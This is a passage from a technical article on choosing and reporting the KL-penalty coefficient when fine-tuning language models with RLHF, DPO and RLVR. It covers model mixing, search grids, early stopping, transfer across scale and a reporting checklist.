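In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and found that chat scores were still close to their peak at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.2. They retrained the model only at that value, so testing eleven settings required one new training run. The retrained model closely matched the original's chat score and scored higher on mathematics and on a set of standard benchmarks overall.

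A large λ can severely degrade the text. Zephyr's answers started to lose coherence at λ = 10. In a task that required rewriting arguments in natural prose, a different model at λ = 5 copied them word for word and added stray characters.

Mixing also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models must run. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising coefficients and retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes another option, training a single model to match the mixed distribution. The ε-DPO method of Lee and colleagues uses the same mixing formula during training, with λ very close to 1, where the approximation should be most accurate.

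### When the imitation misleads

The derivation assumes that training reached the best policy for its β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, gives some evidence on how far real training falls short. It compares the nominal KL coefficient with the one implied by the trained models' behavior, and finds that the two differ by a constant factor c in each training setup. The factor departs from 1 at smaller coefficients, which the paper attributes to unfinished training. If a model trained at β = 0.1 behaves like the best policy for β = 0.15, setting λ = 0.5 approximates the best policy for β = 0.3 rather than the nominal 0.2. The mixed model may still be useful, but a team that retrains at β = 0.2 will get a different model.

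Mixing also can't reproduce effects that depend on the path of training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to output 1 or 2, and nearly all ordinary runs with coefficients up to 0.03 settled on one number. Suppose the starting model favors 1 over 2 by odds of 3 to 1, and training at β = 0.001 raises those odds to a million to 1. Mixing the two models with λ = 1/30, to imitate β = 0.03, gives odds of only 4.6 to 1, so the mixed model would still output both numbers, while a model trained at β = 0.03 would probably settle on one.

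This limits the method in RLVR, where differences between small coefficients seem to come mostly from the path of training. A team can't use it to predict whether a run at β = 0 will become unstable after 500 steps. It is better suited to RLHF and DPO, where the question is usually how far to move from the reference.

### Grids and early stopping

When new runs are necessary, they should use values of β spaced by a constant factor, because the best policy depends on the ratio of reward to β. Ten evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.1 put six runs between 0.05 and 0.1, a factor of only two. Four runs at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 cover a thousandfold range. β = 0 needs a separate run, because a grid spaced by a constant factor never reaches zero.

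A grid of values ten times apart only finds the right region. In the simplified model from the section on training setups, a tenfold change in β changes the final KL a hundredfold, so the grid could easily skip the best value. A second round can then try values two or three times apart. If the best value tested lies at the edge of the grid, as in the creative-writing sweep, the team needs to extend the grid before calling that value an optimum.

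Stopping weak runs early also saves computing time. Suppose a team starts eight runs, keeps the best four after 100 steps, the best two after 200 and the best one after 400, then trains that one to 800. If each surviving run resumes from its checkpoint, the total is 2,000 steps, compared with 6,400 for eight full runs. This scheme, called successive halving, works when early rankings predict final ones.

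Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, combine early stopping with a joint search over the learning rate and its schedule, two clipping limits, the KL coefficient and the number of responses per prompt. Searching jointly matters because a higher learning rate can call for a higher KL coefficient. Their program trains a small model from the same family as the target model, uses the results so far to predict which settings will do well, and picks the next trial by its expected improvement per unit of time.

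The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. The defaults are the verl library's recommended settings, and BOHB is an existing search method.

| Target model | Default settings | Random search | BOHB | Search with a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.8% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 81.2% | not reported | not reported | 82.9% |

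The paper's headline gains of 5.8% to 111.6% over the defaults are for the Llama model only. For Qwen-3 14B, the relative gains on the four benchmarks are about 2%. Still, random search alone beat the defaults on both models where the team tried it, so a few joint trials can be worthwhile without a sophisticated program. Each score is for a whole configuration, so it doesn't show how much the KL coefficient contributed.

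Chen and colleagues stop a trial if its KL grows too fast for several steps in a row, or if its reward falls sharply or stays at zero. In a sweep of β, the KL rule needs a loose threshold. KL starts at zero, so its relative growth is large early in any healthy run, and a strict threshold would tend to stop the trials with the lowest β before anyone could tell whether those values work.

Response length can be another warning sign. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), runs typically became unstable once 10–15% of responses were cut off at the length limit.

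### Transfer to longer runs

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results at small scale predict results at large scale. They fitted each run's accuracy on held-out problems with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where C is the computing time so far, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the eventual ceiling, C_mid the time needed for half the gain, and B the steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000 closely.

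These predictions support replacing some long runs with shorter ones, but they only extended runs by a factor of two to three, so they don't justify extrapolating tenfold. The team also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the data, out of the fit because early training often departs from the curve. Many informal sweeps end within that period.

Their results also show how successive halving can go wrong. According to the fitted curves, a run with a batch size of 768 had made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while a run with a batch size of 2,048 had made about 15%. But the larger-batch run had the higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.610, and a team that kept whichever run was ahead at 4,000 GPU-hours would have discarded it. Fitting a curve helps only if the runs are long enough to estimate the ceiling.

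Khatri and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so they did not test how β transfers. Their results for clipping limits suggest that how well a setting transfers depends on the method. The limits published for GSPO did not work well in their setup, and limits roughly ten times larger did better. Small changes to those larger limits made little difference. With CISPO, a loss that caps each token's weight, limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. With DAPO's loss, changing the upper limit changed the performance ceiling.

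*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that in pretraining, the best learning rate for a 136-million-parameter model stayed nearly optimal for larger models but changed when training ran for more steps. A penalty's effect also builds up over training, so a β tuned in a short run is at least as suspect for a longer one.

### Transfer to larger models

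Chen and colleagues' search is evidence that settings chosen on a small model can improve a larger one. They also report that the KL coefficient transferred better than the learning rate, but their search covered a tenfold range of coefficients and a 200-fold range of learning rates, so a coefficient that transferred badly could do less harm.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) shows that the same KL coefficient can coincide with very different amounts of drift. It describes training models of four sizes to act as sellers, all with the same recipe, β = 0.04 and the k3 estimate in the loss.

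| Model size (parameters) | Final KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.0088 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.0157 |
| 12 billion | 0.022 |
| 31 billion | 0.0485 |

The largest model drifted more than five times as far from the reference as the smallest. The smallest barely improved and its entropy stayed high, so training probably hardly changed it. A sweep of β on that model would have shown little difference between coefficients, because the penalty has almost no effect so close to the reference. If a sweep on a small model shows little difference, a team should check that training changed the model before trusting the result.

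A fixed KL target may transfer better across models than a fixed β. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes using a target of 6 nats for five models with 70 to 410 million parameters, without per-model tuning. This shows that one recipe can work for several models, but not that 6 nats is the best target for any of them.

Stability may not transfer from small models to large ones either. When GSPO runs diverged, Khatri and colleagues could recover their 8-billion-parameter model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but restarting failed for a much larger model. A developer may therefore keep a penalty that seems unnecessary in small tests. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) gives this reason for keeping the KL loss in larger-scale training despite its small effect on final scores. This is a reasonable precaution, though small tests can't show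 that it helps in larger runs.

A practical compromise is to run the coarse grid on a small model, then test the chosen β on the full model along with values three times higher and lower. If the three values rank differently on the two models, the small sweep was a poor guide.

### A short reporting standard

The earlier checklist was for readers who want to reuse a coefficient. To judge the evidence for that coefficient, they also need to know how the team chose it. The table lists eight items and checks the β sweep by Raychev and colleagues against them. That sweep is reported more openly than most.

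| What to report | What the paper gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value and units | β = 0.02 by default; the printed loss shows that it multiplies a log-ratio | present |
| Estimator and placement | β inside the DPO loss; a separate KL measurement, smoothed | partly present |
| Reward scaling | a judge picks the better of two responses, so there is no reward scale | present |
| Values tried | 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, with results for all five | present |
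| Seeds | no number for the sweep | missing |
| Final KL and entropy | no KL for the last rating; no entropy in the main text | missing |
| Selection metric | rating by the gold judge on fixed validation prompts | present |
| Range over which the result held | smallest β tested did best, in runs of 260 steps on creative writing | present |

The same project shows why the list should include where the KL term is applied. When the team trained its reasoning judges, the launch script switched off the KL penalty in the reward but switched on a separate KL loss with a coefficient of 0.00003. Someone who checked only the first setting would have recorded β = 0. Raychev and colleagues point this out and add that they couldn't recover the exact configuration of every run. Their original description gives a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, while the surviving script has 1,500. Saving the full configuration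 automatically with each run would prevent this.

Running multiple seeds takes the most compute, but a team doesn't have to repeat runs at every coefficient. Khatri and colleagues ran one configuration three times, found that the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and treated differences within 0.02 as ties in their other comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the noise may be larger at a less stable setting, but this is much better than no estimate.

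### Cost and secrecy

A developer who can afford only one large run has no sweep to report, which is a good reason not to demand one. Reporting most of the list still takes almost no extra work, because training programs already record KL and entropy, and the team knows which values it tried. "We copied 0.001 from another project and tested nothing else" is a useful report, since readers then know not to treat the value as tuned.

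Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because companies may not want to reveal their reward design, data or computing budget, and a coefficient means little without some of these. Khatri and colleagues observe that even detailed reports, such as those on Magistral and Kimi k1.5, describe training recipes but don't include extensive experiments showing why those choices beat the alternatives.

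A company could still disclose how sensitive its result is to β without giving the value it used. For example, it could say that it tried five values across a hundredfold range with one run each, that results on its selection metric stayed within one point except at the highest value, and that the final policy was 12 nats per response from the starting checkpoint. Competitors could not reproduce the model from this, but other researchers would learn whether the choice of β was critical and how strong the evidence for it was.
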